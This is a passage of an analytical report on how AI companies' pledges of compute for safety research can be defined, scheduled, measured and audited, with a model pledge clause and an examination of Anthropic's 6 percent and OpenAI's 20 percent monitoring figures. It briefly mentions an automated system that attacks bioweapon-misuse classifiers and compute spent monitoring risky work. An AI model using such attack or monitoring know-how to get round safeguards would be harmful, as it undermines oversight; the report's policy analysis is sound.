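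Recent commitments with dates are easier to check. In December 2026 the White House announced that leading AI companies would hire outside auditors by 31 December, and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, set January dates for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. These commitments may prove weak in other ways, but on 1 January anyone can ask a company to name its auditor.

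Postponing safety research can also make it less useful. In Gan's model, safety findings lower the danger at every later stage of AI development, so an early discovery protects more than a late one. The model therefore gives safety research more compute early on, relative to what customers get. This result assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. If the amount matters more, there is a stronger case for doing the research in later years, when capacity is much larger.

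A company may have good reasons to start small. OpenAI arguably did, since it planned to build an automated researcher before scaling it up. Such a company can write the slow start into its schedule. If the company in the example promised 5 percent of its compute in the first year, 10 in the second, 15 in the third and 25 in the fourth, it would deliver 845 unit-years, slightly more than under a flat 20 percent pledge. Outsiders could still check after twelve months whether it had kept to the plan.

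### Choosing the meaning afterwards

Suppose that after four years the company's logs show 45 unit-years of safety research. If the pledge meant 20 unit-years, the company has delivered more than twice what it owed. If it meant 80, the company has delivered just over half, and if it meant 800, about 6 percent. A spokesperson can therefore say that the company kept its promise and a former employee can say that it fell far short, and both can be telling the truth.

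The company has an advantage in this dispute because it sees the logs before it has to explain what it meant. It can benefit from the public's generous interpretation when it announces the pledge, then defend itself later with a narrower one, without changing the wording. For example, OpenAI's answer to the senators was consistent with the line about "many teams" in its original 2023 post.

A later explanation that the pledge was meant narrowly doesn't prove bad faith. The company may have intended that meaning all along and worded the pledge carelessly. Outsiders can't tell, so even an honest company's explanation sounds like an excuse. The company could easily have protected itself by publishing a worked figure with the pledge, such as "we expect this to be about 80 unit-years, of which 20 fall in the first year".

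Regular reports limit how long an argument like this can last. They need to cover the whole period of the pledge, because a company can give safety research a lot of compute one week and little the next. Anthropic's 6 percent figure covers only one week. Nothing suggests that the company chose that week to look good, but a year-long pledge needs figures for the whole year.

Late verification can undo much of a cap's benefit. SB 27 would start its cap in April 2027 but require independent verification of compute reports only from October 2028, as Lifland and colleagues point out. In those 18 months, a company that triples its capacity every year would grow to about five times its size. Voluntary promises often lack checks too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which assesses leading AI companies, found that their safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds,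 truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. Even if an audit finds a shortfall, the company may face only bad publicity unless there is a remedy.

### The case for flexible wording

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep a pledge vague. Nobody in 2023 knew which safety methods would work or how much compute they would need, and a plan that made sense then might waste chips now. If Anthropic had reserved 20 percent of its compute for safety in the second quarter of 2026, and its researchers had used those chips only 60 percent of the time, it would have spent about $450 million on idle chips.

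Needs can also change suddenly. Constantin reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened and attacked its own research systems, and put its largest planned training run on hold. A rigid annual plan would not have allowed for that. And if critics punish every company that misses a precise target but ignore those with vague targets, lawyers will advise companies to make vague promises or none.

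This last worry is the most serious, but a company can address it by firmly promising a smaller share of its compute. The smaller pledge would attract less publicity, but it may give safety researchers more compute. In the example, a firm promise of 1 percent of all compute would deliver 40 unit-years, twice as much as the 20 percent pledge on its narrowest reading. A promise of 5 percent would deliver 200.

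Because research needs are uncertain, the company should commit to a minimum that it can adjust under a rule it has already published. Gan modelled a regulator that must fix constant shares of compute before knowing how well safety research works. Committing early did only slightly worse than deciding afterwards, unless the safety work also made models more capable. The result comes from one model with invented numbers, so it isn't conclusive, but it weakens the claim that a company must know its research needs before it can commit to a share. A minimum also leaves a company free to do more in an emergency.

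A company has to state the conditions for an adjustment in advance so that outsiders can check whether the adjustment was legitimate. Lifland distinguishes limits that depend on a stated condition, such as a capability threshold, from "ad hoc adjustments" that a company makes as it goes along. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggests an "if-then" rule of this kind for automated AI research. If the research crosses a danger threshold set in advance, companies would have incentives to move resources into making it safer or into spreading the benefits of AI.

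A pledge can set its deadline by model capability instead of by date. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes tying the share of compute for safety to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The strongest public model scored 169 when a damaging hack took place in 2026, and ptd wants 25 percent of compute to go to safety by 205, with more to follow as models improve. A capability deadline protects against faster progress than expected. But the company may control when its newest model is scored, so this kind of deadline works better in addition to a dated minimum than as a replacement for one.

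A pledge should include a rule that lets the safety team lend out hours it doesn't need, provided it can get the chips back quickly. If the company owes hours from an earlier period, it should repay them as percentage points of its current capacity. In the example, 5 percent of capacity is 5 units in the first year and 15 units a year later, because capacity has tripled. If the company repaid only 5 units then, it would give up less than 2 percent of its capacity.

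### A model clause

The clause below defines all eight terms. Its numbers are placeholders, except for the 90-day limit on installation, which is based on the roughly three months that one large cloud company reported needing in 2025. At 10 percent, the company in the example would owe 400 unit-years over four years, and outsiders could detect a shortfall four months after the start.

> 1. **Share and period.** From 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2030, the Company will provide at least 10 percent of its Total Compute to Safety Research in every calendar quarter.
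>
> 2. **Base.** Total Compute means the full capacity, over the quarter, of all AI chips that the Company owns, rents or controls, including idle chips and chips that serve customers. A chip counts from its first job or from 90 days after delivery, whichever comes first.
>
> 3. **Unit.** The Company will count in H100-equivalent GPU-hours. It will publish its conversion ratios before each year begins and use them for both Safety Research and Total Compute.
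>
> 4. **Recipient.** The Head of Safety Research decides which projects receive the compute. If the Company abolishes this post, the board will name a successor within 30 days, and the Company's obligation continues.
>
> 5. **Eligible work.** Safety Research means research whose main purpose is to make present or future AI models less likely to cause serious harm. It excludes routine monitoring, safeguard classifiers, tests that the Company needs for a product release, and work that makes models substantially more able. Doubtful cases do not count.
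>
> 6. **Access and lending.** Safety Research jobs have the same priority as capabilities research. The Head of Safety Research may lend unused hours to other teams. Lent hours count towards the minimum only if the Head can recall the chips within three days, and only up to one fifth of the minimum.
>
> 7. **Adjustment.** The Company may lower the next quarter's minimum to no less than 7 percent if the Head of Safety Research states in writing that the projects cannot use more and the Company publishes that statement before the quarter begins. The minimum rises to 15 percent in the quarter after any Company model, released or not, scores 180 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Company will obtain a score within 30 days of finishing each model.
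>
> 8. **Reporting.** Within 30 days of each quarter's end, the Company will publish its Total Compute, the compute it provided to Safety Research, the hours lent and the likely error. An independent auditor with access to the usage logs will check these figures before publication.
>
> 9. **Remedy.** If the Company falls short, it will add the missing percentage points to the next quarter's minimum. Until it has made up the shortfall, it will not begin a training run larger than any it has completed.

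## How GPU access is granted inside a company and how its use is measured

Suppose a company has defined every term of its pledge, and a researcher on its safety team wants to train a model on 256 GPUs for two days. Managers first have to give the project a budget. Then a scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, has to find 256 free GPUs and keep the job on them until it finishes. The team can lose compute at any of these steps, and some of the losses don't show up in a total of GPU-hours.

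### The budget and the quota

OpenAI reviews its research projects every one to two months. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet. The company divides its compute accordingly, partly to show its roughly 500 researchers which projects matter most. Chen said the hardest decision is telling people that OpenAI can't fund their project for now, and that some staff try to get GPUs through "backroom deals". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company's most intense internal conversations are about who gets compute.

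Frequent reviews let managers drop a failing project and back a promising one, but they fit badly with a multi-year pledge. A year-long safety project has to keep its allocation through six to twelve of these rankings, compared with four under the quarterly budgets that Fortune (2024) reported. If managers rank safety projects against everything else each time, the ranking determines safety's share of compute. To keep a pledge, they would have to set the promised share aside first and then rank safety projects only against each other.

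The budget then becomes a quota. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two clusters of connected machines at Meta, with about 24,000 GPUs between them, where each project's allocation sets the maximum number of GPUs that its members may use. Such a quota stops a safety team from using more than its share of GPUs, but it doesn't reserve that share for the team.

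Meta's clusters run on Slurm, free software that schedules jobs on large computers. Other companies may use different software, and Forlini reported that Anthropic spent years building its own system. But any scheduler needs rules for which jobs run first and which can interrupt others, and Slurm's rules are public.

### Waiting in the queue

The researcher submits the job and it joins a queue. A large training job needs all its GPUs at once, so one that needs 256 can't start when only 200 are free.

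Slurm gives each waiting job a priority score, and the company decides how much each part counts. One part, "fair-share", compares the compute the company promised a team with what the team has recently used. Teams that have used less than their share move up the queue. Slurm's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* manual page explains that a team that has passed its share may still run jobs on machines that would otherwise be idle, so fair-share is not a fixed allotment.

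AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggests weights for AI clusters that give fair-share half of the possible points. The table applies these weights to two invented jobs of the same size on the same group of machines.

| Source of points | Safety job, waiting for 3.5 days | Product job, just submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-share (up to 5,000) | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Urgency class set by the company (up to 2,500) | 0 | 2,500 |
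| Time in the queue (up to 1,000) | 500 | 0 |
| Total | 4,500 | 5,000 |

The product job goes first, even though the safety team is further below its share. By default, a job stops gaining points for waiting after a week. The safety job would then have 5,000 points, tying with the next new product job.

A job with a high score may still wait, because Slurm first considers jobs that may interrupt others, then jobs with reserved machines, then jobs submitted to the groups of machines the company ranks higher. If a company puts all product work in a higher tier, fair-share decides only who gets the GPUs that product work leaves free.

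Fair-share also gives little weight to older use. Under the default settings, past use loses half its weight every seven days, so use from four weeks ago counts for a sixteenth as much as current use. A team that has had no GPUs for twelve weeks therefore ranks barely higher in the queue than one that has had none for four. A company that wanted the scheduler to support a yearly pledge could switch this decay off and reset the count every January. Slurm has a setting for each.

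By default, Slurm counts only the use of ordinary processors (CPUs) toward a team's fair share, so administrators have to add weights for GPUs themselves. If they give old and new GPUs the same weight, a team on old chips uses up its fair share as quickly as a team on new ones while getting much less work done.

### Interruptions

After a job starts, a more urgent job can still take its GPUs. According to Slurm's *Preemption*, the scheduler can cancel the interrupted job, return it to the queue, or suspend it until the urgent job ends. This feature is off by default. If a company turns it on, Slurm gives jobs no warning before interrupting them unless the company sets a warning time. The company can also protect every job from interruption for a minimum period.

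Meta protects jobs for two hours before a higher-priority job can replace them. On the larger of its two clusters, 10 percent of all jobs ended because a higher-priority job took their place. Large jobs there tend to have high priority and small ones the lowest. If other companies work the same way, safety experiments are at a disadvantage whenever they are smaller than the training runs for the next model.

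A team can lose GPUs without anyone deciding to take them away. Kokolis and colleagues saw one job on 1,024 GPUs crash and restart 35 times, and its restarts took GPUs from lower-priority jobs on the same cluster, interrupting them 548 times.

An interruption delays a job and also erases any progress since its last save. Kokolis and colleagues found that larger jobs at Meta typically save hourly, which makes the average loss half an hour. For the safety researcher's 256 GPUs, that is 128 GPU-hours. The log still records those hours as use, so a team that other teams often interrupt can report more GPU-hours than an uninterrupted team that got the same result.

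A company can reasonably interrupt running jobs, because otherwise it would have to keep chips idle for urgent work or make that work wait for days. Interruptions also let a safety team borrow idle chips that it would otherwise never get. They become a problem for a pledge when the company counts borrowed time as if the team could rely on it.

### What the log contains

After a job ends, the Slurm scheduler can list the account that ran it, the resources requested and allocated, when it was ready to run, when it started and ended, how long it waited, how often it restarted and how long it was suspended. Dean and Larsen want research logs to also include the type of GPU, the code and data, and any AI agent that started the job. These details would help someone judge what the work was for, which they can't tell from a scheduler's record of times and chips.

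The summaries that managers read are cruder. Slurm's *sreport* counts resources as "used" whenever the scheduler has assigned them to a job. If the researcher's 256 GPUs spend an afternoon waiting for data, the whole afternoon counts as use. Machines reserved for particular teams also count, even when they are empty, and Slurm divides the idle time equally among the teams with access. If a company reserves 100 GPUs for a safety team and a product team, and neither uses them, each team's total grows as if it had used 50.

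Reorganisations can distort the totals too. If a company moves a safety team's account to another part of the organisation, the team's earlier GPU use stays under the old heading, and a report on the new heading omits it. Someone checking a year-long pledge would have to add the use recorded under both headings.

### Five units

A company can express the same year of safety work in at least five units, each of which leaves something out.

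| Unit | What it measures | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | Chips multiplied by the hours a team held them | How fast the chips were and whether they were busy |
| H100-equivalent GPU-hours | GPU-hours adjusted for the type of chip | How the company chose the adjustment |
| Operations | Individual calculations | How precise the calculations were, and chip time spent waiting |
| Utilisation | The part of the available capacity in use | Who used it, and how large the capacity was |
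| Money | What the company paid | Differences in price and the year of the actual use |

Two worked examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) show how misleading GPU-hours can be. In one, a company trained a model with 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100, an older chip. In the other, a company used 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. The second company used less than twice as many GPU-hours, but training its model took more than six times as many operations.

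However, a count of operations measures how much work the chips did, not what the company gave up to meet its pledge. Suppose two teams each hold 256 GPUs for two days. One runs them at 40 percent of their top speed and the other, which is testing many small models, at 20 percent. The second team performs half as many operations but keeps everyone else off the chips for just as long. An H100 can also do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a team can double its count by switching to lower precision.

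People easily confuse two meanings of utilisation: the proportion of GPUs that jobs occupy, and a chip's actual speed as a percentage of its maximum. Kokolis and colleagues report averages of 83 and 85 percent for Meta's clusters, probably in the first sense. The Commission uses the second sense, and its examples assume 50 percent. A cluster at 83 percent in the first sense and 50 percent in the second would perform about 42 percent of the operations it could in theory.

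Spending is the easiest measure for outsiders to find, because companies report it to investors. But if the price of a GPU-hour rises by 30 percent, a company can spend 30 percent more on safety compute without providing more hours. Companies can also record costs in different years from when they use the compute. Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI's compute spending for 2024 included $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute that it spread over several years in its accounts. The $1 billion is a poor guide to how many chips researchers had in 2024.

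For a pledge, H100-equivalent GPU-hours are the best of the five measures because they show how much capacity the company gave up and adjust for chip speed. Their weakness is the conversion from hours on other chips to H100 hours.

### Converting one chip into another

To convert GPU-hours on different chips to a common unit, a company multiplies the hours on each type of chip by a ratio and adds up the results. The ratio depends on which of the chips' speeds are compared. The Commission's examples put the A100's top arithmetic speed at 300 trillion operations per second and the H100's at 989 trillion, which makes an A100 worth 0.3 of an H100. But chips also have to fetch numbers from memory, and the A100 does this at about 0.6 of the H100's speed. Arithmetic speed tends to limit large training runs, while memory speed often limits a model that is writing text.

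Suppose a company has 4,000 H100s and 1,000 A100s, and gives all the A100s to its safety team. The team has 20 percent of the chips, but 13 percent of the computing capacity if measured by memory speed and 7 percent if measured by arithmetic speed. All three figures are accurate, so a company with a target of 10 percent would be tempted to report one that meets it.

If the company publishes its ratios, as Dean and Larsen propose, outsiders can see which method it chose. To redo the calculation with another method, they also need to know how many hours of each type of chip went to safety and to everything else. A table of these hours would therefore help, though companies may object that it reveals their purchasing plans to competitors.

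### The European Union's counting rule

An official method for counting compute already exists. Under the EU's AI Act, companies face extra duties if they train a model with more than a certain number of operations, so they need a way to count them. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines offers two. A company can work from the model's design, which for many language models means multiplying the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. Or it can work from the hardware:

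C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the chips' top speed and U the average utilisation. For a mixture of chips, H is the average weighted by the number of each type. All operations count equally, whatever their precision.

Companies may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions. The Commission allows this much error partly because companies may have to make the estimate before training ends.

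A 30 percent margin is tolerable for a threshold, where it matters only for models close to the line, but it is much too wide for measuring the share of compute that goes to safety. If a company reports 20 units of safety compute out of 100, and both numbers may be off by 30 percent, the true share could be anywhere from 11 to 37 percent. The uncertainty would usually be smaller, because some errors affect both numbers equally and cancel out. A company with complete logs should do far better than 30 percent, because it would be counting hours that have already passed.

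The rule also covers the wrong work for measuring a company's safety share. It includes the compute used to generate private training data, even discarded samples. But companies may leave out testing a finished model, attacking it to find weaknesses, and exploratory research that improves a model only through what people learn. A good deal of safety research falls into these categories. So does much of the other research at a company like OpenAI, where, according to Chen, exploration takes more compute than training the final model. A company could therefore follow the EU rule and reveal almost nothing about its safety share. A pledge can still usefully borrow the Commission's published formula, stated margin of error and duty to write down assumptions.

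### How 20 percent becomes 4.6 percent

Suppose a company gives its safety team 20 percent of its chips by number. They run at one third the speed of the rest, which is roughly how an A100 compares with an H100 in arithmetic. Other teams' urgent jobs also take them over so often that the safety team has them only 60 percent of the time. If the company's capacity would be 1 with fast chips throughout, then:

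- **The team's usable capacity:** 0.20 × 1/3 × 0.60 = 0.04
- **The company's total capacity:** 0.80 + (0.20 × 1/3) = 0.867
- **The team's share:** 0.04 ÷ 0.867 = 4.6 percent

The slow chips alone reduce the share from 20 to 7.7 percent, and the limited availability accounts for the rest of the reduction. If interruptions also made the team lose half an hour of work in every two hours that it has the chips, its productive capacity would fall to 0.03 and its share to 3.5 percent.

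To tell whether the company neglected the safety team, one has to compare the team's missing GPU time with that of other teams. If every chip in the company were out of service 40 percent of the time, all teams would lose the same share of their GPU time, and the safety team would still have 7.7 percent of the working capacity.

### Records of whether the team could use its chips

The scheduler doesn't record the most revealing information, which is the requests that managers refused. If managers turn down a project in a ranking like OpenAI's, nobody submits a job, so nothing enters the log. The company would need a separate list of who asked for GPUs, when, how many they asked for, how many they got and why. With such a list, the Superalignment team's complaints about refused requests would not have depended on the memories of anonymous sources.

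Slurm records how long each job waits between becoming ready and starting, or being cancelled if the researcher gives up. A manager or outside auditor can usefully compare the typical wait for safety jobs with the wait for capabilities jobs of the same size. The comparison has to include the records of earlier attempts, because Slurm resets the submission time when an interrupted job goes back to the queue. Without those records, a job that has been repeatedly interrupted for a week can look newly submitted.

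For interruptions, the log records the number of restarts and how long the job was suspended. Kokolis and colleagues combine waiting and lost work in one measure, which divides the time a job made real progress by the total time it was running or waiting to run. If the safety researcher's job needs 48 productive hours, waits for 24 and loses 8 to interruptions, the result is 48 out of 80, or 60 percent. The lost hours are hard to measure exactly, and Kokolis and colleagues could not reliably track them across a whole cluster, so they assumed plausible values.

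These records help explain why a team used less than its quota. If the team had few refusals, short waits and few interruptions, it probably lacked engineers or had no experiments ready to run. Long waits and many refusals suggest that the company didn't make the promised chips usable. Staff can distort the records, since discouraged researchers stop asking and a team with a grievance can submit many jobs it doesn't need. The list of requests helps here too, if it describes each experiment well enough for someone outside the team to judge whether it was worth running.

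## Which computing counts as safety work, and what companies have reported

The hardest step in working out a safety share is deciding which jobs were safety research. A scheduler's log can show that a team held 256 GPUs for two days, and conversion ratios come from a table, but classifying the jobs takes judgement because much of the work that makes models safer also makes them more capable.

Training on human feedback is the best-known example of computing that serves both safety and product development. People compare a model's answers, and engineers train the model to give more of the kind that people prefer. Alignment researchers developed much of this method to make AI systems do what people intend. It also turned language models that only continued a text into assistants that customers would pay for. A company that runs this training today could fairly describe the GPU-hours as either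 alignment research or product development.

Many other kinds of safety work also make models more useful or capable. A model that admits when it doesn't know something is both more honest and more useful. A team that builds an automated alignment researcher, as OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to, has also built most of an automated capabilities researcher. Some safety work has little overlap with capabilities work, such as planting a flaw in a small model to try out a test, which doesn't improve anyone's chatbot.

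### Sorting by team, purpose or effect

The easiest method is to count GPU-hours by team, since the scheduler already records which account ran each job. But safety teams do some ordinary engineering, and other teams do some safety research. The count also depends on how the company organises its teams, so the Superalignment team's GPU-hours would have dropped out of it as soon as OpenAI disbanded the team.

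A company can instead count research whose main purpose is to make models less likely to cause harm. This definition is closest to what most people mean by safety research, but the company can rewrite the project description that states the purpose.

Classifying research by its effect avoids this problem, because the test is whether the work made models more capable, whatever the researchers intended. But researchers often don't learn the effect until months later. Almost any careful study of a model also teaches them something that could help with the next one, so very little research would count as safety work under a strict version of this test.

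The model clause for a pledge therefore tests both the purpose and the effect of the work. People will still argue about which work makes models "substantially more able", but over fewer projects.

### Definitions written for slowing AI down

Two detailed attempts to distinguish safety work from capabilities work appeared in November 2026. Both come from people who want to pace AI development, so they define capabilities work carefully and treat safety work as part of what is left over.

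Westover and Sheffield judge a definition of "capabilities activities" by what would happen if companies had to follow it. Under a good definition, cutting the compute for these activities would slow AI progress substantially, even if companies tried to get around the definition. The definition would also be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on whether a project counts, even when they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

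Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would pass all of these tests. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety, and because they think outside access to models spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They therefore allow for exemptions, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If the exemptions prove too hard to judge, they suggest dropping one or both of those two.

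Dropping the safety exemption would make a cap easier to enforce, but it could hurt safety research. Every GPU-hour for a safety experiment would use up part of the company's allowance for capabilities research, so a manager with a tight allowance would have a new reason to refuse the experiment.

Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities compute if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even when the same work also helps safety. Their breakdown puts research with minimal side benefits for capabilities under non-capabilities R&D and all other research under capabilities R&D. A project therefore counts as capabilities research unless someone shows that its benefits for capabilities are minimal. They apply the same test to internal inference.

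"Any" effect and "minimal" side benefits are in some tension, since a project with a tiny benefit for capabilities fits both descriptions. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't give a precise definition and that many edge cases exist. They think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't use the exempt category for work that greatly advances capabilities.

That is reasonable for slowing AI but not for measuring safety research, because the safety category is much smaller. Suppose Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company, which uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 4 percent for non-capabilities research, misclassifies work that uses 2 percent of its compute. Its capabilities figure would be off by about 3 percent, which hardly matters for slowing AI, but its non-capabilities figure would be off by half.

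Dean and Larsen would have both AI models and people classify the jobs. Misclassified capabilities work is one of the forms of cheating that worry them most, partly because it can happen without explicit deception. If everyone at a company knows the target, staff can decide a few hundred borderline cases in favour of meeting it. One remedy they propose is to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. A project that uses a tenth of the category's compute would have about a 96 percent chance of appearing in 30 draws, so readers would probably see the largest projects the company had labelled as non-capabilities work.

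Research that doesn't advance capabilities isn't necessarily safety research. A study of how offices use chatbots, for example, may make models neither more capable nor safer. If a company reports that non-capabilities research took 4 percent of its compute, safety research took at most 4 percent.

Lifland avoids this problem by suggesting a separate line for safety research, next to AI research and development (R&D) and inference for outside users. "AI R&D" then excludes safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes measures of how far AI is taking over AI research, includes safety in the term. For a company with 4 points of safety research and 64 of capabilities research, safety research would equal 6.3 percent of AI R&D by Lifland's definition and 5.9 percent by the paper's. With 20 points and 48, the figures would be 42 and 29 percent.

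### One company and many safety shares

The choice of categories matters even when nobody disputes how any job is classified. The same invented company also uses 4 percent of its compute for safeguard classifiers and 21 percent to serve customers, including the 2 percent whose data goes back into training. Another 7 percent is idle. Suppose all of its non-capabilities research, listed as "other research" in the table, is safety research.

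| What counts as safety | What it is a share of | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other research | All compute | 4 ÷ 100 | 4% |
| Other research | All research | 4 ÷ 68 | 5.9% |
| Other research and classifiers | All compute | 8 ÷ 100 | 8% |
| Other research and classifiers | All research plus classifiers | 8 ÷ 72 | 11.1% |

The highest of these figures is nearly three times the lowest, though all four come from the same logs. Smaller choices also shift the result slightly. The 4 percent rises to 4.3 if the company leaves out idle chips, and the 5.9 percent falls to 5.7 if it counts the customer data it trains on as part of capabilities research.

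Counting work that helps both safety and capabilities can change the reported figure more than any of the choices above. Suppose that 6 of the 64 percentage points of compute spent on capabilities research also make models safer. If the company counts half of that work as safety research, safety's share of research compute rises from 5.9 to 10.3 percent. If it counts all of it, the share is 14.7 percent, or 19.4 percent with the classifiers included. A company that gives 4 percent of its compute to purely safety research could therefore announce a figure of nearly 20 percent without misreporting any GPU-hours.

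Companies should report the compute used by classifiers separately from other safety compute. Classifiers arguably count as safety work, since they stop misuse and use chips that could otherwise serve more customers. But they screen traffic, so their use of compute tends to grow with sales. If a company's customers and its classifiers' compute both doubled, a safety total that included classifiers would rise even if researchers received no more chips.

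The size of a reported increase also depends on whether the share is of all compute or only of research compute. Dean and Larsen's second breakdown shows how the company would divide its compute after moving some away from capabilities research. Customers get 51 percent, classifiers 11, capabilities research 19 and other research 11. Other research rises from 4 to 11 percent of all compute, which is 2.75 times as much. As a share of research compute, it rises from 5.9 to 37 percent, more than sixfold, because capabilities research has also shrunk. The share of all compute is the better guide to what safety researchers received, and the share of research compute is the better guide to how the company balances safety against capabilities.

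Neither measure shows where the extra compute came from. Suppose the original company doubles its other research from 4 to 8 points. That work's share of all research becomes 11.1 percent if the 4 extra points come from customers, and 11.8 percent if they come from capabilities research. The two shares are almost the same, but the company slows its capabilities research only in the second case.

The difference is central to Gan's model because taking compute from capabilities research delays later models and gives safety researchers more time, while taking it from customers does not delay them. Customers can still be a good source. In a baseline where full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, most of it early, lowers that chance to 51 percent. This is within one percentage point of the result for the best rule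 Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. These percentages depend on invented inputs, but they are a good reason to ask for a full breakdown of compute by category, from which readers can calculate whichever share they care about.

### Anthropic's figure of 6 percent

Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, and published the estimate on 17 September. It presented the figure as conservative, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Anthropic did not count work that advanced both capabilities and safety as safety research, and it left compute for safety classifiers out of the figure entirely.

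The nearest equivalent in the invented company is therefore the 5.9 percent. If Anthropic's classifiers used as much computing relative to its research as that company's do, adding them would raise the 6 percent to about 11. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much the mixed work would add. To its credit, Anthropic chose the stricter treatment in both cases, though it could have published and defended a much more flattering number.

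If research and development still took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute, as Gan estimates for 2025, safety's 6 percent of research compute was about 3.6 percent of the total. Judging by Anthropic's share-offering accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. If research took 73 percent, the safety share of all compute would be 4.4 percent. At Anthropic's second-quarter spending rate, 3.6 to 4.4 percent comes to roughly $200 million to $250 million every three months. These estimates are rough because they mix dollars with GPU-hours and use figures from different periods.

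IT之家 also reports Anthropic's warnings that the measurements are prototypes and that comparing companies would require common methods and independent verification. Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute doesn't directly measure the effort put into it. The company also expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate the pace of frontier development.

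The warning about effort is true, but a company could use it to excuse almost any number. A record of refused GPU requests would show whether the warning explains this number.

A percentage measured over one week can also jump while the safety team's own use stays the same. Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute, and safety uses 6 of them. If a training run that uses 30 units ends just before the measured week, and those chips go to customers until the next run starts, safety's share of research compute rises from 6 percent to 8.6 percent.

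One week of data also can't show a trend. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures research output instead of compute, and finds a "very robust downwards trend" in Anthropic's safety share. Its author adds that the true share may not have changed, because the capabilities side of Anthropic may just have become more vocal. Output and compute can easily move in different directions, so the finding is more a reason to want further compute figures from Anthropic, calculated in the same way, than evidence of decline.

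### The disputed 12 percent

Anthropic gave a second figure for the same week, about 12 percent, but news reports disagree about what it measures. IT之家 reports that it is safety's share when only AI-driven research and development is counted. EconoTimes reports that it is AI-driven work's share of all research and development compute.

Safety research as a whole used 6 percent of all research compute. If IT之家 is right that 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research went to safety, then safety research relied on AI more heavily than capabilities research did, and AI-driven research used at most half of the total. If EconoTimes is right, the 12 percent figure has no bearing on safety.

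Anthropic also estimated that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate comes from a sample of about 15,000 tasks, which Claude sorted and a separate Claude model graded by how much of the work AI did. A task that takes an engineer a morning may use almost no compute, so the figure is compatible with either reading.

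IT之家's version seems slightly more likely, because Anthropic was trying to show how it divides compute between safety and other research. Under either version, the share of research compute that went to safety was not 12 percent, so that figure is not a higher alternative to the 6 percent.

### Hard cases from Anthropic's own plans

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of dated safety goals last revised on 19 October 2026, contains several projects that are hard to classify. One is an automated system that attacks the classifiers meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. Anthropic compared it with outside experts who had competed for rewards on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations and took a day or two, while the experts had taken weeks or months. Building such a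 system is safety research by most definitions, but running it every week as a routine check looks more like maintaining the classifiers, which the 6 percent figure excludes.

Another project checks that the text leaving Anthropic's servers came from a particular model and that nobody has tampered with it. Its purpose is security, but the prototype runs on the same inference that serves customers. A company might count this compute under security if it sorts by team, or under customer use if it sorts by workload.

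A third example shows how safety compute can fall for a good reason. Anthropic had been checking samples of its training data against its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. The checks found nothing that other reviews had missed, so the company stopped running them routinely. If they counted as safety research, this change reduced the share of compute used for safety but probably didn't make Claude less safe.

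Anthropic also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for signs of trouble. These records would make it much easier to sort computing jobs by what they did. Anthropic would also have to decide whether to count the compute used for the search as safety work.

None of the roadmap's dated goals sets a target for the share of compute. The disclosed 6 percent figure covers one week in July, and Anthropic would not break any promise in the roadmap if the next figure were 3 percent.

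### Why OpenAI's 20 percent is a different quantity

OpenAI's 20 percent overhead for monitoring and Anthropic's 6 percent have almost nothing in common, so they don't show that OpenAI does three times as much for safety. Constantin reported that OpenAI says it won't bill customers for its overhead.

Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of all its research compute, while the size of OpenAI's overhead in relation to the whole depends on how much work the system covers:

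monitoring's share of all compute = 0.2 × c ÷ (1 + 0.2 × c)

Here c is the fraction of the company's other computing that the system monitors. If it monitored all of that computing, monitoring would take 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or 16.7 percent, of OpenAI's compute, so the overhead cannot reach 20 percent. Since the system covers only OpenAI's riskiest work, c is probably well below one. If c were 0.25, monitoring would take 4.8 percent.

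The compute used for monitoring also grows with the amount of risky work. If OpenAI ran twice as much of that work, it would use about twice as much compute for monitoring without doing any more safety research.

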